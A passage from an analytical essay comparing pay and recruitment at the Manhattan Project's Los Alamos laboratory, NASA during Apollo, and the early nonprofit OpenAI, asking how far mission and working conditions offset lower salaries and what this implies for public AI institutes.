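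The freeze could have cost a scientist a significant amount of pay, though far less than AI researchers forgo today. If a scientist stayed at $400 for two years while another employer would have given raises of 10% a year, they would have ended up earning 17% less than the $484 they could have made elsewhere. Stern's biologists gave up about the same share to publish. This example probably overstates the loss, because wartime controls restrained raises everywhere.

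Long hours also lowered scientists' hourly pay. The official week was 48 hours, but they often worked much longer, and their contract did not allow overtime pay. Someone who worked 60 hours earned 20% less per hour than someone who worked 48 for the same salary. In return, the laboratory did not dock their pay for absences.

### Pay in the rest of the project

Scientists elsewhere in the Manhattan Project seem to have done better on pay. The personnel history written by the Manhattan District, the army organisation in charge of the project, concludes that the staff of research contractors, mostly universities, "probably" received the largest salary increases of any employees it covers. A separate volume covers Los Alamos.

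The District gave two reasons for these increases. Scientists who joined the project lost some of the advantages of academic life, such as royalties, lecture fees, prestige and the freedom to choose their own research. They also now worked beside people from industry, which had traditionally paid more. In many cases the District thought scientists were asking for too much, but it paid them because the project could not succeed without them.

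Scarce specialists recognised their bargaining power during the war and used it, which is nearly the opposite of the usual story that they took lower pay. Some of the increase may reflect the move from a ten-month year to a twelve-month one, as in the professor's case, but the District also meant to bring academics' pay closer to industry's.

### What the scientists did give up

Life at Los Alamos was hard enough that an ordinary employer would have expected to pay extra. The first arrivals lived in crowded guest ranches around Santa Fe, often with young children, and travelled to work on a poor road in unreliable cars. For a year and a half, staff could not leave the local area or meet outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. From December 1943, military censors read their mail.

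The project paid other workers extra for putting up with such conditions. At Hanford, the remote site in Washington state that produced plutonium, the Manhattan District approved unusually high factory wages because of the isolation, living conditions and danger. Construction workers there who had good attendance for three months received a bonus equal to the cost of their journey from home, and a second bonus after three more months. Los Alamos offered bonuses to machinists who would come without their families.

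Hawkins describes no such premium for scientists. He writes that isolation and restrictions weighed heavily on technical and administrative recruits, but that scientists largely overcame these drawbacks through "their interest in the work and recognition of its importance". His records of departures up to June 1945 fit this account, with scientists making up a very small share of those who left and skilled workers a large one. He attributes this partly to a difference in motivation.

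The scientists appear to have gone without the compensating differential that isolated work normally brings. That is good evidence that they valued something about the work, but it doesn't show how much, because nobody recorded what extra pay they would have demanded for equally remote work that was dull or unimportant. Scientists also had stronger reasons than machinists to stay, above all the draft.

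### Recruiting the first scientists

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Berkeley theoretical physicist who directed the laboratory, struggled to recruit at first. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *University Laboratories* reports that by January 1943 only one of the men he had approached, the physicist Robert Bacher, had agreed to come. Many of the people he wanted were already doing other war research and had commitments they could not break.

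At Princeton, the physicist Robert Wilson led a team working on a method of separating uranium isotopes until the government chose a rival method and closed the project. That left them, as Wilson later put it, "a research team without a problem", and they signed up for Los Alamos together. Their former chief, Henry DeWolf Smyth, complained that Oppenheimer had taken his best physicists. From then on James Conant, who headed the federal committee responsible for defence research, cleared each approach with the candidate's superior first. If the candidate hesitated, Conant or General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, wrote to say how important it was to make "this sacrifice for the war effort". For most of these candidates, the sacrifice meant leaving useful war work and familiar colleagues for a remote and secret place.

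The most serious objection was to military control. Groves planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory, with the scientists as commissioned officers, and Oppenheimer agreed. But Bacher and Isidor Rabi, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory, thought a military environment was unsuitable for research, according to the Atomic Archive's *Oppenheimer and Groves*. Other scientists feared that a chain of command would lead to bad scientific decisions.

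Conant and Groves offered a compromise in a letter to Oppenheimer dated 25 February 1943, which Hawkins reprints. The laboratory would start as a civilian organisation and would not put its scientists into uniform before January 1944. Nobody who joined as a civilian would have to accept a commission. Oppenheimer would direct the research and be responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff. At the laboratory, scientists could discuss the whole project at a weekly colloquium, although the army normally told people only what their own task required.

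According to the Atomic Archive's *Recruiting the Staff*, Bacher came but promised to resign the moment the army took over. The army never took over. Rabi stayed in Massachusetts and served as a consultant. These concessions cost very little money and directly addressed what the candidates disliked. They resemble the freedom to publish that Stern's biologists valued, except that no one at Los Alamos had to accept a lower salary to get them.

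### From a small team to a large laboratory

Senior scientists became easier to recruit than junior ones. Hawkins writes that the laboratory needed few of them, that its members usually knew them already, and that many were anxious to join. The laboratory needed many junior scientists, and secrecy ruled out recruiting trips to universities. The original plan was for about a hundred scientists, but the working population doubled roughly every nine months.

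Secrecy also made it difficult to recruit people by appealing to the mission. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who recruited for the project, recalled telling candidates that the work was "more important than the discovery of electricity" and that he would explain once they arrived. He said this almost always worked. Since those recruits could not yet judge the project's purpose, they were responding to Seaborg's reputation and the promise of something extraordinary.

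In November 1943 the laboratory asked Dean Samuel Arnold of Brown University to help find junior staff. It also arranged for M. H. Trytten of the federal National Roster of Scientific and Technical Personnel to visit universities and hire young scientists for it. But much of the growth came from the army, which assigned enlisted men with technical skills to the Special Engineer Detachment. By May 1945 this unit supplied 1,055 of the laboratory's 2,231 staff. About 29% of its members had college degrees, mostly in engineering, chemistry, physics and mathematics.

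These soldiers went where the army sent them and earned army pay. The main financial reward for good technical work was a military promotion, and for several months the unit's commander and the laboratory had no settled policy on who should get one. Most married soldiers could not bring their wives. They probably endured more personal hardship than the civilian scientists, but their service is poor evidence of willingness to accept low pay, because they could not turn the job down. Los Alamos attracted a distinguished core of volunteers and then relied on conscription for much of its expansion.

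### Why they joined

Scientists who knew the project's purpose often cited fear of a German bomb. In *Feynman on Los Alamos*, Richard Feynman recalls that when he was a doctoral student, Wilson told him the secret of the Princeton project and invited him to a meeting that afternoon. Feynman refused and returned to his thesis, but after about three minutes he began to think about Hitler getting the bomb first. He went to the meeting at three o'clock and had a desk by four. He later moved to Los Alamos with the rest of the team.

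Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, abhorred the idea of using his knowledge to build an atomic bomb, but he joined the project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Germany from using one. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight* calls him the only prominent scientist to do so before the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

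Rotblat quit because his mission had ended. Most of his colleagues stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Some may have wanted to end the war with Japan, and most people on the project did not learn until after the war how little the Germans had achieved. Still, fear of Germany is a weaker explanation for why scientists stayed than for why they joined.

The physics also strongly attracted scientists. John Wheeler, the leading physicist at Hanford, compared the work to building the first steamship or the first aeroplane. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) quotes many people who remembered Los Alamos as a time of adventure and fellowship. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division there, thought it had been the great time of the scientists' lives. Scientists who remembered the work this way might have wanted it even if its purpose had mattered less to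 them.

Robert Christy, another physicist, said he left the Illinois Institute of Technology for the project's Chicago laboratory because he found the work more interesting than teaching twelve hours a week. He then went to Los Alamos because Oppenheimer, his former teacher, asked him to. Like most of Oppenheimer's students, he said, he would "more or less follow him to the ends of the earth".

Many of Christy's colleagues felt a similar loyalty. Thorpe and Shapin found that scientists repeatedly credited the laboratory's success to Oppenheimer's personal qualities, though this view came mostly from physicists and not everyone shared it. Bethe remembered that Oppenheimer made each person feel their work mattered to the whole project. An employer cannot count on finding such a director, and staff who join because of one person may leave when that person does.

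Production workers more often mentioned money. Jerry Saucier, a reactor operator at Hanford, recalled that wages were better than average and called them the only incentive. Most of the project's workers did not know its aim, so even those who joined out of patriotism were supporting the war in general rather than the bomb.

These recollections come from scientists who joined the project and leave out those who declined. None of those who joined describes having to choose between the project and a much better-paid job, so their accounts can't show which motive would have led them to join despite a large pay cut.

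### What else could they have done?

Ordinary academic research had largely stopped. Feynman recalled that his colleagues at Princeton dropped their own work and stripped their laboratories for equipment. Hawkins writes that the country's scientific resources were already "fully mobilized" for war work when Los Alamos began recruiting. Many of its first scientists were on leave from universities and came directly from other temporary war jobs.

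For a physicist recruited to Los Alamos, the best alternative was often another war laboratory with much the same terms. Conant and Groves told Oppenheimer that conditions at Los Alamos would be essentially similar to those under a normal Office of Scientific Research and Development contract, and that draft deferment would work in practically the same way. A physicist who chose Los Alamos over radar research might have given up a pleasant city and work already under way, but probably not much salary.

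For younger men, the alternative could be the army. The average age of civilian scientists at Los Alamos in May 1945 was 29.4, and the most common age was 27. Local draft boards decided who could stay in civilian work, and the project asked them to defer men it considered essential. In February 1944 the War Department barred its contractors from seeking deferments for men under 22. When the army drafted essential young scientists from Los Alamos, the laboratory had them sent back as soldiers to do the same work.

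A young scientist who could keep his deferment only by staying in war research might therefore have gained financially from a modest civilian salary. Suppose the laboratory paid him $250 a month and the army would have given him pay and keep worth $100. By the formula used earlier, his pay gap would be minus 150%. Another war laboratory might also have protected him from the draft, but ordinary research probably would not have.

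Wage controls limited what other employers could offer. Companies needed federal approval for many raises, and a national formula limited how large they could be. According to the Manhattan District, a worker who left while his employer still needed him could be refused a certificate of availability, which in principle kept him out of other work for sixty days. The controls were imperfect, as the scientists' own raises show, but they made it much harder for employers to outbid one another.

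A frontier AI laboratory today can offer ten times a government salary to someone who faces no draft and can resign at will. A government could recreate part of the wartime situation only by restricting private laboratories, perhaps by treaty. Apollo is a closer parallel here because NASA had to compete with private employers at a time without general wage controls.

The Manhattan Project supports the claim that able scientists will accept isolation, secrecy and long hours for urgent, absorbing work, at least for a few years and when their previous pay is roughly protected. The government never offered them half their pay, let alone a tenth, so the project provides no basis for estimating how many would have accepted.

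### The departures after the war

Many scientists wanted to return to civilian life as soon as the war was over. A history published by the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information calls keeping staff Groves's most serious short-term problem in the months after Japan's surrender, before he began making longer-term plans in early 1946. The problem was worst at Los Alamos, where many technicians also wanted to leave.

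Some academics joined temporarily, having arranged to return to their university posts. From September 1944 the laboratory prepared contracts for staff on leave from universities. The first contracts covered six months and, if the project ended, continued until the start of the next academic year. Younger staff had interrupted their education, so after the war the laboratory organised lecture courses to help them catch up.

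Thorpe and Shapin note that many scientists returned to their universities with relief but remembered that they had never had so much fun, so the rush to leave does not mean they had been unhappy. The emergency ended at about the same time as universities resumed normal work and the government began to lift its controls on labour. It is therefore impossible to tell from the departures how much people had stayed at Los Alamos for the mission and how much for lack of alternatives.

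The draft continued to restrict younger men after the victory over Japan. The Manhattan District tried to keep its scientific teams together and supported deferments for young scientists whose work it still needed. In 1946 the draft again reached men aged 26 to 29, and the District then required contractors to check with it before hiring men of draft age who had left the project, so that nobody could return simply to avoid the army.

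Pay became harder to hold down once scientists could move. The project's laboratories began to accuse each other of poaching staff, and scientists complained about their salaries and working conditions. The District appointed a committee under Professor Loomis of the University of Illinois, which in March 1946 recommended higher pay and more generous employment policies. In June the District adopted these recommendations as the ceiling for future raises. By the end of the year it was considering uniform pay policies across the national laboratories, partly to reduce competition between them.

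## How did NASA staff Apollo on government salaries?

Apollo, the American programme to land people on the Moon, took place in peacetime. The Cold War gave it urgency and the military draft continued, but engineers could turn down a job at NASA, the civilian space agency, or leave it for a company that paid more. NASA also could not promise to match a recruit's old salary, whereas Los Alamos tried to. Apollo is therefore a better test than the bomb project of whether a mission can make up for low pay.

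NASA hired thousands of engineers on government pay, but by the mid-1960s companies and universities employed about nine in ten of the people working on its programmes.

### Resignations over small pay gaps

When NASA opened in October 1958, it took over the staff of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a government research body that had been losing engineers to industry for years. Levine (1982), in *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era*, reports that NACA and then NASA lost more than 250 experienced staff between January 1955 and early 1960. They had typically served for 11 years, and 73 of them went to three companies.

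Executives who moved to industry typically gained between $1,000 and $3,000 a year. A hypothetical NASA salary of $12,000 would therefore have been 8% to 20% below the industry salary, a gap no larger than the one Stern's biologists accepted in order to publish. Gaps of this size alarmed the agency. Levine doesn't count the people who had similar offers and stayed, so the resignations don't show what share of the staff would accept such a gap.

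NACA already had ten better-paid scientific positions, which Congress had given it in 1949 on a model created for the Defense Department two years earlier. Congress meant them for recruiting outsiders, but NACA's leaders gave them to existing staff. They reasoned that any outsider they could attract would probably be less able than their own division heads, who would resign if a newcomer earned more.

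### Excepted positions

The Space Act of 1958, which created NASA, let its Administrator appoint up to 260 scientists, engineers and managers outside civil-service rules and set their pay. These "excepted positions" could pay up to $19,000 a year, or $21,000 in ten cases. On NASA's first day, the Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, ruled that special posts inherited from its predecessor, NACA, counted towards the 260. Congress had authorised up to 90 of these inherited posts, so the Space Act may have added as few as 170.

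Congress raised the limit to 290 in June 1960 to make room for senior staff from the army rocket team led by Wernher von Braun. In October 1961, after President Kennedy had committed the country to a Moon landing, Congress raised the limit again, to 425.

Excepted positions could pay little more than the top civil-service salary. Just before a 1962 pay reform, the highest ordinary grade paid $18,500, only $500 less than the usual ceiling for an excepted post. NASA benefited mostly from the flexibility these posts gave it. The Civil Service Commission controlled the limited number of senior grades, but the Administrator could create an excepted post for a particular engineer and set the salary without asking Congress. AISI's allowances, by contrast, are paid on top of civil-service salaries.

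In October 1962 James Webb, NASA's Administrator for most of the Apollo years, asked for 750 excepted positions, an increase of 325. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed agencies' spending for the president, refused the following July. Cost can hardly have been the obstacle. If each extra post had cost $5,000 a year more than an ordinary one, the total would have been about $1.6 million a year. That is about 0.03% of NASA's 1965 budget, which was $5.2 billion according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a NASA history.

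Senior government posts drew political attention that large contracts did not. In 1966 the chairman of the Civil Service Commission warned Webb that Congress would severely criticise them both if NASA kept adding high-level positions. By then NASA was using the 1962 reform, which let agencies create senior research posts outside the usual quota with the Commission's approval. NASA had just over 700 people in the top grades by mid-1966.

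Excepted staff rarely made up more than 2% of NASA's workforce. Most of its engineers earned ordinary government salaries, although NASA had unusual freedom in choosing them. From 1962 it ran its own entrance examination for aerospace specialists, which let it decide what experience to look for and how to score it.

As NASA grew, the share of its new scientists and engineers who came from industry rose from 32% in 1961–62 to 41% in 1963–64, while the share from other parts of the federal government fell from 40% to 29%. The 1962 pay rise may have helped, but without the recruits' previous salaries it is impossible to tell whether they took a pay cut.

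### The Bell Report

In April 1962 David Bell, the federal budget director, sent Kennedy the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962). This review of how the government bought research became known as the Bell Report. Bell, Webb and the heads of other research agencies signed it, calling the difference between government and private pay "one of the most serious obstacles" to hiring and keeping first-class scientists, engineers and administrators.

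They wrote that, largely because of pay, the government had failed for at least ten years to get its share of several groups:

- highly recommended new PhDs in mathematics and physics
- young scientists and engineers from the top quarter of their class at leading universities
- experienced specialists in missiles, space and electronics
- senior laboratory directors and scientific managers

The finding covers all federal research, most of it military. The Defense Department expected to spend $7.1 billion on research in the 1963 fiscal year and NASA $2.4 billion. NASA may have found recruitment easier than the average agency because it could offer work on a Moon landing. The signatories also ran the agencies that wanted permission to pay more.

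They proposed that a senior official personally approve any salary above about $25,000 that a research contractor charged to the government, which gives a rough idea of the pay gap at the top. An excepted post at $19,000 paid 24% less than a $25,000 job, and one at $21,000 paid 16% less. The $25,000 was only a suggested threshold, and some contractors' managers presumably earned more. Still, these gaps are far smaller than the 85% pay cut an AI researcher with a £1 million offer would take for a £150,000 public salary.

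Pay was only part of the problem. The signatories called challenging work "the most important element" in a successful research organisation, and they thought contractors often got the more interesting assignments while government laboratories got the routine ones. A contractor working on Apollo could offer engineers both better pay and a part in the Moon landing. NASA was therefore not the only employer that could use the mission to recruit, and the same is true of a public AI institute.

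Later in 1962 Congress raised the top ordinary salary from $18,500 to $20,000. Levine writes that the reform gave NASA a chance to recruit executives but did not make senior federal pay truly comparable with industry's. In the early 1970s, when NASA was under orders to hire more minority staff, most of the few black scientists and engineers entering the job market could still earn considerably more in industry than at NASA.

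### How contracting got round the pay limit

Government contractors did not have to follow civil-service rules on salaries, hiring or dismissal, so NASA could use them to get the work of engineers it could not afford to employ directly. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, while its contractors' staff grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. NASA spent between 80% and 90% of its budget on contracts.

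According to the history, all these contractor employees worked on Apollo, but Levine's totals imply that the figure covers every NASA programme. Levine also gives separate figures for human spaceflight, which was mostly Apollo. In June 1964, 50,350 scientists and engineers worked on human spaceflight, and only 5,450 of them (11%) were NASA employees.

Across all its programmes, NASA's share of the scientists and engineers fell as the work expanded and recovered a little as it shrank:

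| Mid-year | Employed by NASA | Employed by contractors | NASA's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3,500 | 7,300 | 32% |
| 1962 | 8,200 | 25,000 | 25% |
| 1964 | 12,400 | 68,800 | 15% |
| 1966 | 14,300 | 77,400 | 16% |
| 1968 | 13,715 | 51,350 | 21% |

Contracting did not make these engineers cheaper, because the public still paid their private-sector salaries through the companies. In 1961 most of NASA's research and development contracts reimbursed a company's acceptable costs, including salaries, and added a fixed fee. The Bureau of the Budget noted the odd result that many officials in charge of major research programmes earned substantially less than people who carried out subordinate parts of them for contractors.

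NASA had reasons besides pay to use contractors, so the number of contractors does not measure how many people refused government salaries. The aerospace industry already had factories and experienced teams, and hiring them was faster than building up a government workforce. Spreading the money across the country also won political support. And the Bureau of the Budget limited the number of people NASA could employ, whatever they earned. Webb told the budget director that NASA used contractors for some support work because it had too few staff.

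The armed services also helped NASA cope with its staffing limit. They lent it officers experienced in running missile programmes, who usually stayed for three years and did not count towards the limit. NASA had 323 of these officers at the end of 1966. The Apollo programme's manager, Samuel Phillips, was an air force general. Many of the officers left the services for jobs in industry after their time at NASA.

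The Bell Report attributed part of the decline in the government's own laboratories to competition from contractors for scarce talent, so by paying contractors, NASA was helping to fund the employers that outbid it. NASA still needed able engineers to choose contractors and judge their work, and von Braun argued that such people would stay only if they could work on hardware themselves. NASA's laboratories therefore kept doing some research in-house, partly to retain these engineers.

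Contractors could also cost more. In 1967 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined support-service contracts at two NASA centres. It estimated that using government employees would have saved 19% at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama and 7.4% at the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. That October the Civil Service Commission's general counsel ruled that contracts at Goddard were illegal because company staff were doing the agency's regular work. In 1978 NASA won a long court battle over similar contracts at Marshall.

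Contractors did so much of the work that NASA itself needed only a small share of the country's technical workforce. The United States had about 1.5 million scientists and engineers in 1964, of whom 12,400 (0.8%) worked at NASA. Many of the others lacked relevant skills, but NASA could still fill its posts with people who were unusually keen on its work. A public AI laboratory that needed a large share of its field could not be so selective.

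### Why engineers joined

*NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo* (Fries, 1992) draws on interviews with engineers who worked at the agency in those years, many of whom remembered the work more vividly than the national purpose. William McIver, who joined what became NASA's Lewis Research Center in Ohio in 1957, recalled "very small groups of guys working on really big projects". A new recruit with only a bachelor's degree could help design a rocket engine, choose its fuel, build the instruments and analyse the results. A large company might have paid more but given a beginner one small component to work on.

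Henry Beacham, who came to Goddard from a naval weapons laboratory in 1959, liked the novelty of the research problems that satellites presented, but the space programme itself did not especially attract him. Frank Toscelli had felt drawn to the adventure of space flight for several years when he joined Goddard in 1964. He gave up a senior engineering post at Westinghouse, where he had already worked on a nuclear rocket engine.

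Family, money and location mattered as well. Hank Smith, a former navy pilot, and his wife had bought a house in Florida by the time he finished his engineering degree in 1962. He applied to the nearby office of the Army Corps of Engineers, which happened to be designing the Kennedy Space Center, and moved to NASA in 1964. In the same set of NASA interviews, Paul Dussault recalled building model aeroplanes as a boy and becoming fascinated by orbits at university. But he took his first NASA job in 1960 because he had run out of money halfway through a master's degree.

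McIver, Beacham and Dussault joined before Kennedy announced the lunar goal in May 1961, so that goal cannot explain why they first came. It may explain why some of them stayed, and Levine credits NASA's mission with attracting some of the best engineers in the country. But the same job offered both the mission and the technical work, so it would have appealed to engineers who wanted to solve the hardest problems in rocketry as well as those who wanted to beat the Soviet Union.

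Civil servants also had more job security than contractors' staff. NASA's managers preferred to let companies absorb the rises and falls in staffing. Between mid-1966 and mid-1968, the number of scientists and engineers fell by 34% at contractors and by 4% at NASA. If engineers had expected this difference, they might have accepted lower government pay in exchange for a safer job, which would explain part of the pay gap.

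Like the memories of Los Alamos, these recollections come only from people who joined and often stayed for decades. Smith and Dussault do not describe turning down a much higher salary, so their accounts help explain what made NASA attractive but not how much pay people would give up to work there.

### When the budgets fell

NASA's budget began to decline in the 1966 fiscal year, as the Vietnam War and new social programmes competed for money. At the start of 1966, about 420,000 people worked for the agency directly or through contractors. By 1969, the year of the first Moon landing, the number had fallen to 218,000.

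The cuts to NASA's own staff were much smaller but did disproportionate damage. In late 1967 the Marshall center, which had developed the Saturn rockets for Apollo, learned it would have to cut about 700 people. A union won an injunction that delayed the layoffs until April 1968. Turnover among research and development staff then rose to three times the previous year's level, with especially heavy losses among younger scientists and engineers. Levine suggests that many could find work at the nearby army arsenal. Von Braun thought the worst effect was the break-up of teams that had taken years to form.

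These younger engineers were leaving more than a year before the Moon landing. Marshall's part in developing the rockets was nearly over, and nobody had approved a comparable project to follow it. When a mission has an end date, people can apparently start leaving before then because they worry about their next job.

The job cuts also affected staff who kept their posts, and union membership grew. Under civil-service rules, senior people whose jobs were cut could displace junior ones, so some managers ended up working beside people they had recently supervised. According to an internal report at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, proposed layoffs there had directly affected few employees, but many others took them as a sign of an uncertain future.

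NASA hired 925 college students in fiscal year 1966 and fewer than 200 in fiscal year 1970. Marshall replaced only one in fourteen of the people who left. Hiring limits caused most of this decline, so it does not show that graduates had lost interest in space. As fewer young people arrived and many left, the average age of the staff rose, and the laboratories had less contact with new university research.

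Older engineers later complained that their successors cared more about careers than about engineering. Dennis Whitebread, one of those interviewed, thought that young engineers planned to spend a few years in the profession, take a business degree and move into management. Fries is more sympathetic and suggests that this may have been a reasonable response to having fewer chances to do independent, creative work. McIver recalled meeting a new graduate who was going to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to write software for one part of a very important project. He doubted that she could see enough of the project to appreciate why it mattered.

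## Why did researchers join OpenAI when it was a nonprofit?

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Elon Musk whether the firm should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology on the world's behalf and that its staff receive "startup-like compensation if it works". He thought many of the top 50 or so people in the field would join. That December he and Musk launched OpenAI as a nonprofit with the engineer Greg Brockman, the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever and others.

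OpenAI is a closer precedent for today's public AI institutes than Los Alamos or NASA because it needed AI researchers and had to hire them away from Google and Facebook. The founders wrote down some of the rival offers, and those notes became public because Musk, who left the board in 2018, later sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects founders' messages from the court documents and from OpenAI's posts about the dispute. Each side had reasons to publicise some messages and not others, but the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, so they are better evidence of what people wanted at the time than anything said in court in 2026.

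### The first offers

OpenAI had no shares of its own to give, but its founders were offering recruits a substitute for equity from the start. In November 2015 Brockman was sending out offer letters with a salary of $175,000. Recruits would also get a 0.25% stake in each group of start-ups that Y Combinator backed while they worked at the lab. Musk preferred a cash bonus that staff could convert into shares of Y Combinator or of his rocket company, SpaceX.

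The founders presented the job as a sacrifice. In his draft of the launch announcement, Musk warned that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and hoped that the best researchers would care more about the goal. He told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent.

On launch day, 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, was about to make everyone at OpenAI a large counter-offer. He thought the recruits were all motivated by the mission, but he asked Musk whether he could raise their pay to show that OpenAI would look after them. An hour later he reported that the team felt great and was saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The next day the founders raised every salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counter-offers, evidently because they did not want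 to rely on the mission alone to keep people.

In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what competitors were paying. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, about $1.25 million a year. In April Zaremba told Wired that rival offers had been "borderline crazy" and had put him off, pushing him towards OpenAI. Brown, in *Elon Musk-Linked OpenAI is Paying Researchers Huge Money to Save Humanity*, mistakenly applies the phrase to OpenAI's own offer.

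Four people on Brockman's list had a specific pay figure from a rival employer. The table compares each figure with what OpenAI paid or offered that person, excluding any Y Combinator stake.

| Researcher | Rival's pay | OpenAI's pay | Pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million (Facebook, verbal offer) | $275,000 (founding team's salary) | 78% |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 (current pay at Facebook) | $300,000 (offer, with target bonus) | 63% |
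| John Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind offer) | $275,000 (2016) | −10% |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 (current pay at Google) | $808,243 (2016, from March) | −6% |

Zaremba's pay gap is about as large as those that public institutes now ask AI researchers to accept, but it depends on an offer that Facebook never put in writing. The gap shrinks if the Y Combinator stake counts as pay. Brockman treated a 0.12% stake as equal to a $125,000 bonus, after discounting it steeply because staff could not sell for eight years. At that rate, the founding team's 0.25% was worth about $260,000. If Zaremba received that much every year, his gap would fall to 57%.

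Schulman thought he could negotiate DeepMind up to $300,000. If he was right, he gave up 8% by joining OpenAI. Goodfellow's total includes a one-off signing bonus, so his pay would probably have dropped the following year. Still, neither took a large pay cut to join.

Tulloch was close to accepting OpenAI's offer but worried about losing so much pay. Brockman asked Musk whether to keep the offer unchanged and tell Tulloch to come only if he was excited enough to take the cut, since others had given up more. This would have used low pay as a test of commitment. Musk told Brockman to raise the offer instead, because he thought DeepMind would beat OpenAI unless OpenAI hired the very best researchers. He accepted that existing staff might then need raises too.

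Goodfellow told the founders that money was not his main concern but that he wanted to be able to buy a house in the San Francisco area. A goal like that requires a minimum salary, however appealing the mission, though that minimum was modest compared with what Google was paying him.

### What the tax filings show

American charities have to publish what they pay their leaders and best-paid staff. OpenAI's first filing attracted wide attention when Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported that Sutskever had earned more than $1.9 million in 2016. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* gives the figures for each year:

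| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $1,900,000 | $748,908 | $175,000 |
| John Schulman | $275,000 | $718,728 | $541,667 |
| Diederik Kingma | $172,917 | $545,833 | $385,128 |
| Greg Brockman | $175,000 | $264,201 | $175,000 |

Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers worth "multiple times the dollar amount I accepted", and that others had done the same. If he accepted $1.9 million, and "multiple" means at least two, he had been offered at least $3.8 million. He would then have given up at least half of what he could have earned, as much as many AI safety nonprofits ask of people, while still earning nearly $2 million. But the $1.9 million included a signing bonus, and he may have been thinking of his regular salary. If so, the offers he rejected could have been much smaller.

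In OpenAI's early years, researchers mostly accepted pay that was below their best offer but still high. A researcher who turns down $3.8 million for $1.9 million can still buy a house, support a family and save. One who turns down $300,000 for $150,000 also gives up half, but may not be able to do any of those things in San Francisco. The first researcher's choice is therefore weak evidence of what the second would do, and a public institute can usually offer only the second kind of salary.

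Pay was also very unequal. Sutskever and Goodfellow together received about 41% of all the salaries OpenAI paid in 2016, when it employed 52 people, though many worked only part of the year. In 2017 total pay was $14.6 million, an average of about $266,000 for the 55 people on staff that July. According to Metz, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make between $300,000 and $500,000 in salary and stock at large technology companies. So the typical employee probably earned less than Google or Facebook would have paid, though far more than an academic or a civil servant.

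Schulman's pay more than doubled in the second year and Kingma's more than tripled. Part of Kingma's increase may reflect a short first year, but Schulman had already earned the full founding salary in 2016. OpenAI would not have needed to raise Schulman's pay by $444,000 if the mission alone had been enough to keep him. According to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to the 2018 filing, a committee of board members set the pay of officers and key employees by looking at comparable jobs, as charities commonly do.

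The two exceptions are Brockman, who earned less than several of the researchers he had recruited, and Sutskever, whose salary had dropped to $175,000 by 2018. It is not clear that even they made a sacrifice, because in 2018 both founders were planning a company in which they would own shares. Brockman later testified that he received his stake in OpenAI that year (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Openness and famous colleagues

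Metz wrote that OpenAI's recruiting message appealed to idealists because the lab promised to share much of its work and avoid creating dangerous technology. The promise to share also appealed to researchers who simply wanted to publish. The biologists Stern studied gave up about a fifth of their pay for that freedom.

OpenAI's founders knew that openness helped them recruit. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that giving away AI research could be dangerous, and Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

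This exchange has become one of the most quoted in the dispute because it suggests that the founders were advertising a benefit they expected to withdraw. They were somewhat open about this. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for Wired's fact-checker saying that giving away research was best for now but might not be in the longer term. But a recruit who heard only the public slogan could easily have expected more openness. By January 2018 Brockman was telling Musk that OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers, and that spring the lab wrote in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

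The quality of the staff was another attraction, and OpenAI paid heavily for it. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI start-up, told Metz that an employer who hires a star is also "hiring everyone they attract". If Sutskever's presence made 50 colleagues willing to work for $30,000 a year less each, it would have saved OpenAI $1.5 million a year, most of what it paid him in 2016. OpenAI's other researchers may have accepted lower pay partly because of the few famous colleagues it spent millions on, rather than because of its mission. A public institute with a fixed pay scale can't recruit this way.

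In a January 2018 email that OpenAI later published, Brockman wrote, "We lose people on comp [compensation] currently, but pretty much only on comp." He called the moral high ground the lab's biggest tool and said that keeping it would mean trying to remain a nonprofit. He was asking Musk to back a major expansion at the time, so he had an interest in making recruitment sound like a problem that money could solve. Taken at face value, the remark means that pay was almost the only thing candidates disliked about OpenAI, and that it was decisive for some of them.

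Several of the best-known recruits did not stay long. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist, left with two others to start a robotics company, though he later returned as a part-time adviser. In June 2017 Musk hired Andrej Karpathy away to work at his car company, Tesla. Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, quotes Musk's comment that "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". That October Musk told a colleague at Neuralink, another of his companies, that he had no problem with it recruiting OpenAI's staff. These departures don't show that the mission had lost its appeal, since the researchers may have had research or personal reasons to go, but they left within about two years despite the pay rises.

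### Why the founders wanted investors

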